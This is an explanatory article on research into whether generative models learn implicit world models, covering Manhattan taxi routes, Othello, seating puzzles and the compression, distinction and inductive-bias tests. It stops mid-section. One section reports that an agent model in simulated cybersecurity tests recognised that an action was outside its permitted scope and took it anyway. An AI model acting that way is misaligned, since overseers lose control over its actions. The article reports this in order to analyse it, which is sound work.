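# Building generative models that do what their designers think they do

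## What the agenda asks of a generative model

A generative model is a program that produces text, game moves or other sequences by predicting what comes next. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained one on turn-by-turn directions between the endpoints of Manhattan taxi rides, and it produced valid routes for 99% of new trips. When they forced detours by replacing about one turn in a hundred with a random legal turn, only 69% of its routes were valid.

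Anyone who saw the 99% figure would have supposed that the model had, in some sense, learned a map of Manhattan. The research agenda of Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and their colleagues is to work out what exactly that supposition means, how to test it, and how to build models for which it is true.

### The basic terms

A generative model works on tokens, the units its designers divide a sequence into. In text, these are words or pieces of words. In the taxi data, a trip consists of a number for the starting intersection, a number for the destination, a string of compass directions (SW, SW, NE, N and so on) and a marker for the end. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The notation m(a | s) means the probability that model m assigns to token a after sequence s.

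Training sets the network's weights, the numbers inside it, which start out random. At each position in each training sequence, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The taxi model was trained this way on a dataset of about 120 million tokens. To generate a route, a user gives the model a start and a destination, adds the most probable next token to the sequence, and runs the model again until the end marker appears. The model is never given a street map. Training adjusts it only to predict the next turn better, and anything else it learns is a by-product.

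Developers train a foundation model on broad data, and they or others then adapt it to new tasks. They can adapt it by training it further on a small dataset (fine-tuning) or by putting a few examples in the prompt. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) defines a foundation model more abstractly, as a learning algorithm that takes a dataset D of inputs and outputs and returns a function that predicts outputs for inputs outside D. Under this definition, the interesting behavior is how the model extrapolates from a little data on a new task.

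The state of a situation is the set of facts that determine what can happen next. For a taxi, it is the current intersection and the destination; how the driver reached the intersection no longer matters. In the board game Othello, it is the position on the board and whose turn it is. For a planet circling a star under Newton's mechanics, it is the relative position, the relative velocity and the two masses. Many histories can lead to the same state, and a map or a physical theory is useful largely because it lets people ignore the differences between those histories. In the foundation-model paper, Vafa and colleagues represent a world model as a set of possible states Φ and a mapping φ that assigns each input x its state φ(x). For a game or a street grid, a world model also needs the rules that determine which state each move leads to.

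An implicit world model is the set of states and rules that a generative model behaves as if it used, though nobody programmed them in. Because the definition concerns behavior, a researcher can test for an implicit world model without examining the network's internals, but a good result does not prove that the weights contain anything like a map.

"World model" has another use in robotics, video generation and reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward), where it means a learned simulator. Developers train the simulator to predict what will happen if, say, a robot arm moves left, and planning software runs it forward to compare possible actions. MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models* describes the long-range hope of Vincent Sitzmann, a researcher in this field, that a pretrained system could be loaded onto an unfamiliar robot, which could then explore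 to learn how its surroundings and its own body behave. According to *AI World Models (Keyon Vafa)*, notes on a recorded lecture by a viewer, a-r-r-o-w, Vafa distinguishes the two uses by their purpose. Developers train simulators explicitly on states to get better predictions or plans, not to recover the structure of the domain.

The word "implicit" doesn't always mark this boundary. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses it as Vafa does, but *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls a world model implicit when a network's internal representations hold knowledge of the world. The two literatures do share a concern. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) lists Vafa's tests beside those of robotics and argues that accurate states may matter more than accurate pixels in a simulator used for decisions.

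### Where the agenda comes from

Vafa is a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard. He usually writes with the MIT economists Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan, and on some papers with Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell. In 2026 he presented the work as one program in a series of talks. In *Assessing AI's implicit world models* (2026), at Stanford University in January, he treated whether models do what people think they do as a problem of statistical inference, in which one tries to infer the structure behind a model's behavior from a limited sample of it. In *Testing AI's Implicit World Models* (2026), at the University of Waterloo on March 23 and at NYU three days later, he presented three computational notions of an implicit world model, ranging from definitions based on language theory (the mathematics of which sequences a set of rules allows) to criteria based on human understanding.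 He closed the talk with the wider aim of "building generative models that do what we think they do."

The year before, Vafa and six others had organized *Assessing World Models*, a workshop on July 18, 2025 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vancouver. They wanted to bring together people who search language models for real-world knowledge, people who check generated video against the laws of physics, and scientists who build foundation models hoping to find new theories. The organizers wrote in their announcement (ICML, 2025) that these communities had no unified framework for defining or evaluating world models.

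Mullainathan's talk at the workshop, *Testing for Understanding Requires First Defining It*, contained a proposal for getting one. Anyone who wants to test whether an algorithm understands something should:

1. define "understanding" formally;
2. derive a test from that definition;
3. prove the conditions under which the test is valid.

Researchers often build a benchmark before defining what it should measure. They collect difficult questions, a model answers 90% of them, and readers then argue about what the 90% is evidence for. If the definition comes first, the score is an estimate of something specific, and that estimate can be good or bad.

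The proof of validity is easy to skip because tests for people seem not to need one. Vafa's lecture, in the notes by a-r-r-o-w, compares giving a language model an exam designed for people to giving a computer-vision model an eye exam. Someone who reads the bottom row of an eye chart can probably read a road sign too, because human eyesight fails in a few familiar ways and the chart detects them. An image classifier that reads the same row has shown only that it can classify the letters on eye charts. The chart is a valid test of eyesight only if whatever takes it fails the way eyes fail, and nobody had to state that condition when only people took the test.

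Mullainathan applied the procedure to three notions of understanding, and the group has a paper on each: understanding a concept, understanding the world behind a single task, and understanding the world behind the many tasks of a foundation model. He concluded that many current tests are biased in favor of algorithms and lead researchers to credit models with understanding too quickly.

The procedure can't produce agreement on the definition. A proof shows that a test measures a property as defined, but people may still disagree about whether that property deserves its name. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, Vafa says that the field has no consensus on what understanding would be, and Cheryl Chen, a philosopher at Harvard, holds that genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not. A test on sequences of tokens will not settle Chen's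 point. The group's more modest definitions concern whether a model's outputs fit a stated set of states and rules. A designer who plans to use the model in a new setting needs to know whether they do, whatever philosophers decide to call it.

### From success to structure

The argument that the agenda puts under examination has four steps, and it's worth taking them slowly because the early ones are quite reasonable.

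It begins with an observed success. The routes are valid, or the exam answers are right. Nobody in this debate disputes the scores.

When a model succeeds at a task, people infer a structure that would explain the success. This inference usually works for humans, and Vafa tells the Harvard Gazette that it comes naturally when something speaks like a person and writes proofs and rhymes. He also gives an example in its favor: a language model can correctly say in what order to stack a marble, an inflatable beach ball, a stove pot and a patch of grass so that the marble balances on top, although that question was presumably not in its training data. The obvious explanation seems to be that the model has some grasp of how objects rest on one another.

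Johannes Kepler found geometric patterns that predicted where the planets would be, and Isaac Newton later found the laws behind them. In the 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues say the central presumption of foundation models is that learning to predict sequences can lead to deeper truths of this kind. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because Kepler's model predicted the orbits almost perfectly but could not explain them or solve other problems, and finding the laws was a separate achievement.

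Next, people rely on the inferred structure for tasks that nobody has checked. Without this step, the argument would be unnecessary, because a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another random sample from the same source, whatever produces the answers. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) observes that people used to limit themselves to this kind of conclusion about machine-learning results, and nobody credited a program that classified X-rays well with an understanding of vision. With language models they draw the wider conclusion, partly because they have little choice. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives the example of a business owner who wants a model to answer clients' emails. No benchmark exists for that task, so the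 owner has to judge from whatever the model has done so far.

The wider conclusion would also be useful if it were true. A model that had recovered the streets from taxi directions would give its owners a map of the city without a survey. Researchers already train language models on proteins, genes and chemical compounds, where accurately recovering the structure of the domain would be a scientific discovery.

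Finally, the inference from correct answers to the process that produced them can fail, because two programs may agree on every tested input and differ on the rest. Statisticians have known a version of this problem for decades; the lecture notes by a-r-r-o-w cite Leo Breiman's "Rashomon effect" of 2001, in which models built very differently perform about equally well. For example, a program with a street map gives valid directions, and so, most of the time, does a large collection of rules of thumb about which turn tends to follow which. After a forced detour, the two give different directions.

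One defense of the inference is that a single true map is a simpler explanation than a thousand rules of thumb, and that training on enough data should lead to the simpler explanation. Sometimes it seems to come close: a taxi model that the same team trained on random wanderings handled detours far better than the one trained on shortest routes. But training doesn't directly favor the explanation that a human would find simplest, so the defense has to be checked case by case, and much of the agenda consists of such checks. The group's 2024 and 2025 papers report failure rates for large language models, among them GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, that are several generations old by late 2026. Even if a newer model scores higher, extending its score to a different task still requires some further reason.

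### Changing the model or changing the belief

When a generative model doesn't work the way its designers think it does, developers can change the model. They can use different training data, a different network design, or a training objective other than predicting the next token, or they can join the network to a program that reasons by formal rules. Alternatively, they can leave the model as it is and correct what people believe about it. Vafa pursues both approaches. On his homepage, he writes that models without coherent world models can still be useful if they are effective in the ways people actually use them. He also lists a separate line of work on this second approach, which studies how people decide where to use a model and how well they can direct its output.

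For the taxi model, the first remedy is to improve its internal map, and the second is to warn users not to rely on the model when streets are closed. The warning takes less work, but someone must first find out where the failures begin, which requires the same kind of testing. For some purposes, a warning also doesn't help. A scientist who hopes to learn a law of nature from a model needs the model to contain the relevant structure, and can't continue the project if it doesn't.

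A more capable model does not always match people's expectations more closely. Vafa and colleagues found that where mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because a few good answers had led people to expect too much.

### Misunderstanding and exceeding instructions

A model can also fail to do what its designers think it does for reasons that have little to do with world models. An agent (a model that acts through software tools) may represent its task correctly and still go beyond what its instructions permit. Before the public release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested it on simulated cybersecurity tasks without OpenAI's standard safeguards. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes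 reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope and took it anyway.

In those runs, the model correctly identified the boundary in its reasoning. A more accurate world model would not have prevented the action, and it might have made the simulated attack more competent. Developers can address such behavior through how they train an agent to respond to boundaries, what access they give it and how they monitor it. Real incidents can be harder to classify, because an agent that enters a forbidden system may have misread which systems were forbidden.

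The papers by Vafa, Mullainathan and their colleagues address generative models' failures of understanding and the mistaken expectations people form about the models. The models in these papers give directions, play Othello, predict orbits and define literary terms, and none of these tasks involves a limit on authority that a model could overstep.

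## Does the model keep track of the true state?

The agenda's simplest case is a model that learns one task in a world whose rules are completely known, such as a street grid or a board game. Researchers can write down which sequences are legal in such a world, define what it would take for a model to have learned the rules, and measure how far short it falls. Vafa and colleagues did this in their 2024 paper on taxi directions.

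### What it takes to recover a world

They describe the world as a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), a finite set of states with fixed rules for moving between them. Written out in full, a DFA has five parts:

- Q, the set of states;
- Σ, the set of tokens;
- δ, a function that takes a state and a token and returns the next state;
- q₀, the starting state;
- F, the accepting states.

In the paper's version, every illegal token leads to a permanent reject state, and all other states are accepting. The Manhattan data has 4,580 intersections, which gives about 21 million taxi states, one for each pair of current intersection and destination. The token N moves the taxi north if a street runs that way from the current intersection, and otherwise leads to the reject state.

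Let Lᵂ(q) be the set of all legal sequences that can follow state q in the true world W, and let Lᵐ(s) be the set of all sequences that the model m can generate after the sequence s. The model *recovers* W if

Lᵂ(q) = Lᵐ(s), for every state q and every sequence s that leads to q.

A trained network gives every token at least a tiny probability, so deciding which tokens it "can generate" requires a cutoff. Vafa and colleagues count a token as accepted if its probability is above a threshold ε, which they set at 0.01 in the main experiments. The size of the probability makes no difference above the cutoff, which suits a street map because a street either exists or doesn't.

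Recovery is a demanding standard because the model must be able to generate every legal sequence and no illegal ones. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* cites theoretical results showing that models that learn from samples can at best be sound, meaning that they generate only legal sequences but not necessarily all of them. The paper therefore tests only soundness, using adversaries that build legal chess games designed to push a model into an illegal next move. Given those results, recovery is more useful as a reference for measuring how far a model falls short than as a pass/fail test.

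The definition also applies only when the world is finite, deterministic and already known to the tester. Vafa and colleagues call this their main limitation. They suspect the core ideas extend to richer worlds but don't show it.

### Almost right about the next move

Researchers who studied chess and Othello models before 2024 used the next-token test, which measures the share of a model's top predictions that are legal next tokens. A theorem in the 2024 paper seems to support this test. A model recovers the DFA if and only if, after every valid sequence, it gives positive probability to exactly the legal next tokens.

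The proof has two directions. If the model's continuations match the true ones, then its one-token continuations do too, so it can generate exactly the legal next tokens. In the other direction, a sequence is legal exactly when each of its steps is legal, because nothing leads out of the reject state. The model can generate a sequence exactly when it gives each step positive probability. So if the model gives positive probability to exactly the legal tokens at every step, it can generate exactly the legal sequences.

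But the theorem requires exactness, and the next-token test falls far short of checking for it. The test looks only at the top-ranked token, and even a score of 99% isn't exact. Vafa and colleagues use a game they call cumulative Connect-4 to show how much a model can miss and still score 99%. Players drop disks into seven columns with n rows until the board is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. The state is the number of disks in each column, and a move is legal if the column has room.

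A model that gives every column a probability of 1/7, whatever has happened so far, contains no information about the board. Yet with 1,000 rows, it would score almost perfectly on the next-token test. Each column can hold anywhere from 0 to 1,000 disks, and only one of those 1,001 counts makes it full. The share of states with no full column is therefore (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%, and in all of those states every guess is legal.

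### Where two states part

But different states can allow the same next moves for a long time. Call two sequences equivalent if every continuation that is legal after one is also legal after the other. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, published in 1957 and 1958, states that a DFA can describe a language if and only if the language's sequences fall into finitely many equivalence classes, and that the smallest such DFA has one state for each class. So for any two different states in that DFA, at least one continuation is legal from one state but not the other, though the theorem does not limit its length. For one pair of Connect-4 boards in the paper, the shortest continuation that separates them is four moves long, and others are up to thirty.

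The paper names the two kinds of continuation. The *interior* of a pair of states q₁ and q₂ contains the sequences that are legal from both. The *boundary* contains the sequences that are legal from q₁ but not from q₂, and for which removing the last token leaves a sequence in the interior.

A two-column, two-row version of the game is small enough to work through by hand. We can compare the board (1,0), which has one disk in column 1, with the board (0,1), which has one disk in column 2.

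- From (1,0), the legal continuations are 1, 2, 12, 21, 22, 122, 212 and 221.
- From (0,1), they are 1, 2, 11, 12, 21, 112, 121 and 211.

The interior is {1, 2, 12, 21}. The four sequences legal only from (1,0) are 22, 122, 212 and 221. The boundary is {22, 122, 212}, which excludes 221 because it extends 22, and 22 already distinguishes the boards. Both columns are open on both boards, so testing only the next move could not tell the boards apart.

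Vafa and colleagues compare this true boundary with the one that the model's behavior implies. They take a sequence s₁ that leads to q₁ and a sequence s₂ that leads to q₂, and compute two fractions:

- *Boundary recall* is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂.
- *Boundary precision* is the share of the model's own boundary (the shortest sequences it accepts after s₁ but not after s₂) that really is legal from q₁ and illegal from q₂.

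A model that accepts everything accepts 22, 122 and 212 after both openings. It finds none of the three differences, so its recall is 0.

A model does slightly better with a rule of thumb that accepts any move except a third disk in a row in the same column. It correctly accepts 22 after the opening move 1 and rejects 22 after the opening move 2. But it accepts 122 and 212 after both openings, which is wrong, so its recall is 1/3. Its precision is 1 because the only difference it draws between the two openings is real.

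### Compression and distinction

The two tests in the paper apply these fractions to different pairs of sequences. For *sequence compression*, the tester picks two sequences that lead to the same state, so any difference in what the model accepts after them is an error. The score is the precision, which counts as 1 if there is no difference. For *sequence distinction*, the tester picks two sequences that lead to different states and reports both precision and recall.

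Neither test is enough alone. The uniform guesser treats all histories alike, so it gets a perfect compression score but fails on distinction. The rule-of-thumb model fails on compression as well as distinction. The sequences 112 and 211 lead to the same board, but the model accepts another disk in column 1 after 112 and rejects it after 211.

On a real street grid the boundaries are far too large to list, so the tests rely on samples. To test compression, the researchers pick a state and walk backward from it at random to get two routes of equal length that end there. The model then generates 30 complete continuations after one route, and the pair passes only if every token in them also clears the threshold after the other route. To test distinction, the researchers approximate the true boundary with continuations up to five tokens long and average over 1,000 pairs of states.

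All-or-nothing scoring matches the definition, because a single sequence accepted after one route but not the other proves that the model has not merged them. It also means that a low score can come from rare disagreements, because a pair can involve more than a thousand tokens and all of them have to agree.

### The Manhattan experiment

The taxi data come from rides between January and March 2014. Vafa and colleagues matched each pickup and dropoff to the nearest intersection on a map with 9,846 streets. The records contain only the endpoints, so the researchers supplied the routes themselves in three ways.

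- *Shortest paths* take the shortest route between the two endpoints. This gave 2.9 million sequences and 120 million tokens.
- *Noisy shortest paths* imitate traffic by randomly lengthening the streets, 50 times over, and finding the shortest route each time. This gave 31 million sequences and 1.7 billion tokens.
- *Random walks* start at a random intersection and take random legal turns for a preset number of steps. This gave 91 million sequences and 4.7 billion tokens.

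For each dataset, they trained two transformers (the network design behind most language models) from scratch, one with 89.3 million weights and one with 1.5 billion, and kept the one that predicted unseen data better. This was the smaller model for shortest paths and the larger model for the other two datasets.

The models are excellent route planners. Between 96% and 99% of their routes for unseen trips are valid, and 97% of the shortest-paths model's routes are the shortest possible. The scores for their implicit world models follow, with standard errors of at most 0.02. The representation probe is a small predictor trained to identify the current intersection from the network's internal activations.

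| Training data | Next-token test | Representation probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True street map | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

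All three trained models get the same top score on the next-token test when scores are rounded up, though none is perfect. Their compression and distinction scores differ. The random-walk model almost always distinguishes different states, but for half the states it accepts different continuations after two routes to the same place. When the researchers shortened the continuations to a single token, the same model's compression score rose to 100%. Its inconsistencies appear only further along the route, which the next-token test doesn't cover.

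The random-walk model looks much worse at some values of the threshold ε than at others. Vafa and colleagues repeated the tests with different thresholds on a smaller sample.

| Threshold ε | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

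The paper concludes that the result is stable because the model doesn't do well on everything at any threshold. That's true for recovery. But at a threshold of 0.0001 the model scores 0.79, 1.00 and 0.97, which most people would call a decent map with some faults, while the paper's headline figure of 0.50 suggests a much worse one. The two shortest-path models, however, have distinction scores below 0.5 at every threshold tried. Two other rules for deciding which tokens count as accepted produced the same ranking, with the random-walk model clearly ahead.

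### What happens when a street is closed

Vafa and colleagues forced detours at rates from 1% to 75% of turns. Besides random legal turns, they tried "adversarial" detours, which replace the model's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest. Every detour left a way to reach the destination within the length limit. The table gives the share of valid routes.

| Training data | Type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
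|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Shortest paths | adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

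The 69% for the shortest-paths model is worse than it sounds, because it is about what one would expect if a single detour nearly always ruined the trip. The average sequence in its training data is 41 tokens long, about 38 of them turns. If each turn has a 1% chance of a detour, roughly 68% of such trips will have no detour.

The random-walk model's performance barely drops until detours replace half its turns, which is consistent with its much better distinction scores. With only three models, the correspondence is loose, but it is in the direction the theory predicts.

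### A bad map, or a good map and a lost taxi?

To see the errors together, Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by each model's routes. They sampled 6,400 trips and fed the routes to an algorithm that keeps the true intersections and uses the true streets wherever it can. When a route takes a turn that doesn't exist, the algorithm adds a false street there, choosing the one that lets the route continue legally for as long as possible. It also limits how many streets can leave an intersection and how long a street can be.

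Even with this generous treatment, the random-walk model's map contains streets that are marked northwest but run east, and flyovers over other streets. At the main settings, the algorithm could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes.

The map drawn from the transformer's routes seems too distorted to come from a model that has the right map and makes occasional slips, even if the drawing magnifies them. The researchers took routes from the true map and randomly relabeled turns so that the share of faulty routes matched the transformer's. The map drawn from these routes looks much closer to the real Manhattan than the transformer's map does.

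That control rules out randomly scattered errors, but a model could still have an accurate map and lose track of its position. There is now good evidence that this happens. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activations of the random-walk model and found accurate representations of nearly all the intersections and most of the streets. They trace the illegal moves to moments when the signal for the taxi's current position weakens and the signals for other intersections interfere.

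Their most telling experiment concerns the compression score. At each of 60 intersections, they fixed two 12-move routes ending there and changed only the destination. The compression score fell from 0.983 when the destination was one to four moves away to 0.167 when it was 61 or more moves away, while illegal moves rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand. In 419 of the 420 combinations of intersection and distance, the model's activations correctly placed the taxi at the same intersection after both routes.

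So when this model fails a compression test, it has often correctly treated the two routes as ending at the same corner and then made a mistake somewhere in the long continuation, which isn't the failure the test was designed to detect. The sampled trips are hard because they often leave the taxi at least 60 moves into a ride with at least 20 still to go. Such positions make up 5.4% of those in the routes used to reconstruct the map and 0.1% of those in the training data.

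The diagnosis is still incomplete. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the correct position signal after every move, the compression score on the original test rose from 0.524 to 0.691, which closes only about a third of the gap to a perfect score. The diagnosis also doesn't show that the other models keep track of the taxi's position. In the model trained on shortest paths, the researchers could reliably read off the position at only 13% of intersections.

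The finding changes the explanation of the failure more than it changes the conclusion that the model failed. An implicit world model is defined by how a model behaves, and a model that gets lost on long taxi rides does not behave as if it had the street map, even if the map is there. The distinction matters to someone who wants to fix the model, because a missing map and poor tracking of position need different fixes, and it matters even more to someone who hopes to extract the map.

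Some of the failure also came from stopping the training early. Vafa and colleagues trained for only one pass over the random-walk data. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, found that performance was still improving at that point and trained for six passes. Their ordinary next-token model reached a compression score of 0.65, compared with 0.50 for Vafa and colleagues' model. With random detours at 75% of turns, 85% of its routes were valid, compared with 74%. The two setups may differ in other ways, so the extra training may not account for all of the gain. Changing the training objective raised both figures further.

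### Random play teaches more than expert play

In the Manhattan results, random walks were the least realistic data but produced the best world model. They are hard to compare directly with shortest paths, because the random-walk model was larger and had 39 times as many tokens to learn from. Noisy shortest paths make a fairer comparison, because the model trained on them was as large as the random-walk model and processed more tokens in total, going through its 1.7 billion tokens five times. It still scored 0.05 on compression, and its performance collapsed after a few detours. Beckmann and colleagues compared several network sizes and training objectives and also concluded that the data appeared to matter most.

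Othello shows the same pattern. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing models, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games of random legal moves. The two had scored about equally on earlier tests.

| Training games | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games, 1% random detours | Valid games, 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
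| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The synthetic model is the only one in the paper that comes close to full recovery. Its result shows that the tests are not too strict for a trained network to pass.

In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa explains that two computers playing at random will in theory show every possible move, including bad ones that a champion would never make. A model trained on champions' games sees only a small fraction of the legal positions. It can predict champions' moves well from patterns that hold in those positions, and its training doesn't penalize errors in other positions.

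These tests are somewhat unfair to models trained on expert play or shortest paths. Distinction recall counts a legal move as missed if the model gives it too little probability, but a model of expert play should give terrible moves little probability, and a shortest-path model should do the same for pointless turns. The Manhattan tests also build their routes by random walks, which resemble the random-walk model's training data. These objections explain poor compression less well. A champion's next move depends on the board and hardly at all on how the board came about, so even a perfect imitator of champions should treat two move sequences that reach the same position alike, yet the championship model scored 0.00 on compression.

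The random-walk model learned a much better world model of the street grid than the shortest-paths model did, but its routes are longer. Beckmann and colleagues found that its successful routes on medium-length trips averaged 3.72 times the shortest possible length, because it imitates the meandering in its training data. The shortest-paths model nearly always finds the shortest route.

Training that improves one of the two scores can also lower the other. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reuses the tests on the shortest-path data and reports that training a model to predict several tokens at once made it better at merging routes to the same state, while its distinction precision fell slightly.

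### Language models and seating puzzles

A tester can describe a small world in a prompt to a large language model, even though the model wasn't trained on that world alone. Vafa and colleagues used puzzles in which three people sit in three seats. Each statement, such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1," rules out some of the six possible arrangements, and the state is the set of arrangements still possible. Different statements can lead to the same state. For example, "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" and "B is in seat 2 and C is in seat 3" both leave only the arrangement with A in seat 1, B in seat 2 and C in seat 3.

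The researchers couldn't get token probabilities from these models, so they asked questions. They gave a model one of two equivalent lists of statements, proposed a further statement, and let the model reason in writing before it answered whether that statement was still possible. A model failed on a state if its answers for any of five proposed statements differed between the two lists.

GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements fixed the whole arrangement. It scored 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. The other seven models, from the Llama, Mixtral, Qwen and GPT-3.5 families, solved between 77% and 98% of the puzzles, and none had a distinction recall above 0.57. Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion weights did best on compression with 0.53. (The paper's text puts the highest compression score below 40%, which its own table contradicts.)

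One disagreement again fails a state, so these scores can be low even if the model judges most statements correctly. Suppose a model judges each proposed statement correctly 84% of the time and makes its mistakes at random. The chance that its two verdicts differ on a given statement is then 2 × 0.84 × 0.16, or about 27%, and the chance that it gets through all five without a disagreement is 0.73⁵, or about 0.21, which is GPT-4's score. The result is therefore compatible with a model that usually tracks the possible arrangements but gets about one judgment in six wrong. That error rate is still poor for a puzzle with six possible arrangements, and surprising for a model that made no mistakes on the completed puzzles, but such a model would be far from having no idea of the state.

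No published work appears to have applied compression and distinction to the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. The nearest recent evidence concerns different skills. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) asked three newer models to construct a DFA from a description. On familiar kinds of problem, they succeeded in 84% to 90% of cases, and Grok-4.1-fast-reasoning did best. But a model that can write down an automaton may not behave consistently with one, and the familiar problems may resemble examples in the training data.

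Reasoning models may also keep track of states differently, because they can write the state down and consult what they wrote, while the taxi and Othello models have to carry it in their internal activations. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports that language-model agents mostly act on their written reasoning, even when researchers replace it with reasoning that contradicts the task's history. Whether such a system treats two equivalent histories the same way would depend largely on whether it writes down the same state after each. The seating-puzzle test could check that without access to token probabilities.

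## Does the model extrapolate from the true state?

Compression and distinction test a finished model on a single task, but a foundation model of planetary orbits would be far more useful to a physicist if it also helped with forces. Vafa and colleagues (2025) therefore define a second notion of an implicit world model, based on how a model learns. Under this definition, a foundation model has a given world model if it needs only a few examples of a new task to generalize according to that world's states.

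### Every learner has to assume something

The idea comes from the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Loosely, if any function at all could have produced the data, no learning algorithm predicts unseen outputs better on average than any other.

If four inputs a, b, c and d each have a label of 0 or 1, there are 16 possible functions from inputs to labels. A learner finds out that a has the label 1 and c has the label 0. Four functions agree with that, and b has the label 1 in two of them. If all functions are equally likely, any guess about b is right half the time. A learner can beat chance only if some functions are more likely than others and its inductive bias, the tendency to settle on some functions over others, favors the more likely ones.

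A world model restricts which functions are possible. Suppose that a and b lead to one state and c and d lead to another. If the label depends only on the state, only four functions remain: 0000, 0011, 1100 and 1111, where the digits are the labels of a, b, c and d in order. The same two labels, 1 for a and 0 for c, now determine that b is 1 and d is 0.

The inductive bias probe works in the opposite direction, from a learner's predictions to its bias. The tester makes up many small datasets that are consistent with a postulated world model, adapts a separate copy of the foundation model to each, and collects its predictions on other inputs. The tester then checks whether the predictions vary together in the way the states require. The predictions aren't graded for accuracy, since several extrapolations may be consistent with the world model. For example, if the learner has been given only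 the label of a, nothing follows about c.

### Scoring respect for states

Vafa and colleagues use two scores for a world with finitely many states and labels of 0 or 1. Let m_D(x) be the model's prediction for input x after adapting to dataset D, and let φ(x) be the state of x.

- R-IB, the inductive bias towards respecting state, is the probability that m_D(x) = m_D(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′).
- D-IB, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, is the probability that m_D(x) ≠ m_D(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′).

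Both probabilities are taken over random datasets and random pairs of inputs. The example below shows their values for a, b, c and d if a learner makes the following predictions after three datasets.

| Dataset | a | b | c | d | Same-state pairs that agree | Different-state pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
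| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |

The raw R-IB is 5/6 and the raw D-IB is 6/12, or 1/2. The second dataset contains a violation, because a and b share a state but get different predictions. The third may contain no error, since both states may have had the label 1.

In the experiments, the researchers choose each state's label by a fair coin flip, so two different states get the same label half the time and even a perfect learner has a raw D-IB of only 1/2. The published D-IB scores go as high as 0.99, so they can't be raw. In the appendix, the researchers confirm that they rescaled both scores, but they give no formula. They also describe 0 as perfect and 1 as random guessing, which is the reverse of the caption on the main results.

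The caption must be right, because the same appendix sentence also says that large values mean a stronger bias towards the state. The simplest rescaling that fits is 2 × R-IB − 1 for the first score and 2 × D-IB for the second. This would turn the 5/6 and 1/2 above into 2/3 and 1.

On that scale, a learner that predicts 1 for every input gets a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of 0, while one that flips a coin for every input gets the reverse. A high D-IB is therefore a good sign only when R-IB is also high.

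### Comparing the model with an oracle

Two planets are almost never in exactly the same state, but their states can be close. For such worlds the tester also has to specify a set G of admissible functions from states to outputs, for instance all functions that change smoothly. The paper then replaces "same prediction" with *extrapolative predictability*:

I(x, x′) = −min over h in H of E_D[ ℓ( h(m_D(x)), m_D(x′) ) ]

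Here ℓ is a measure of error, E_D is the average over the synthetic datasets, and H is a family of simple functions. The formula measures how well the best h in H can predict the model's output for x′ from its output for x. Because of the minus sign, higher values mean the output for x′ is more predictable.

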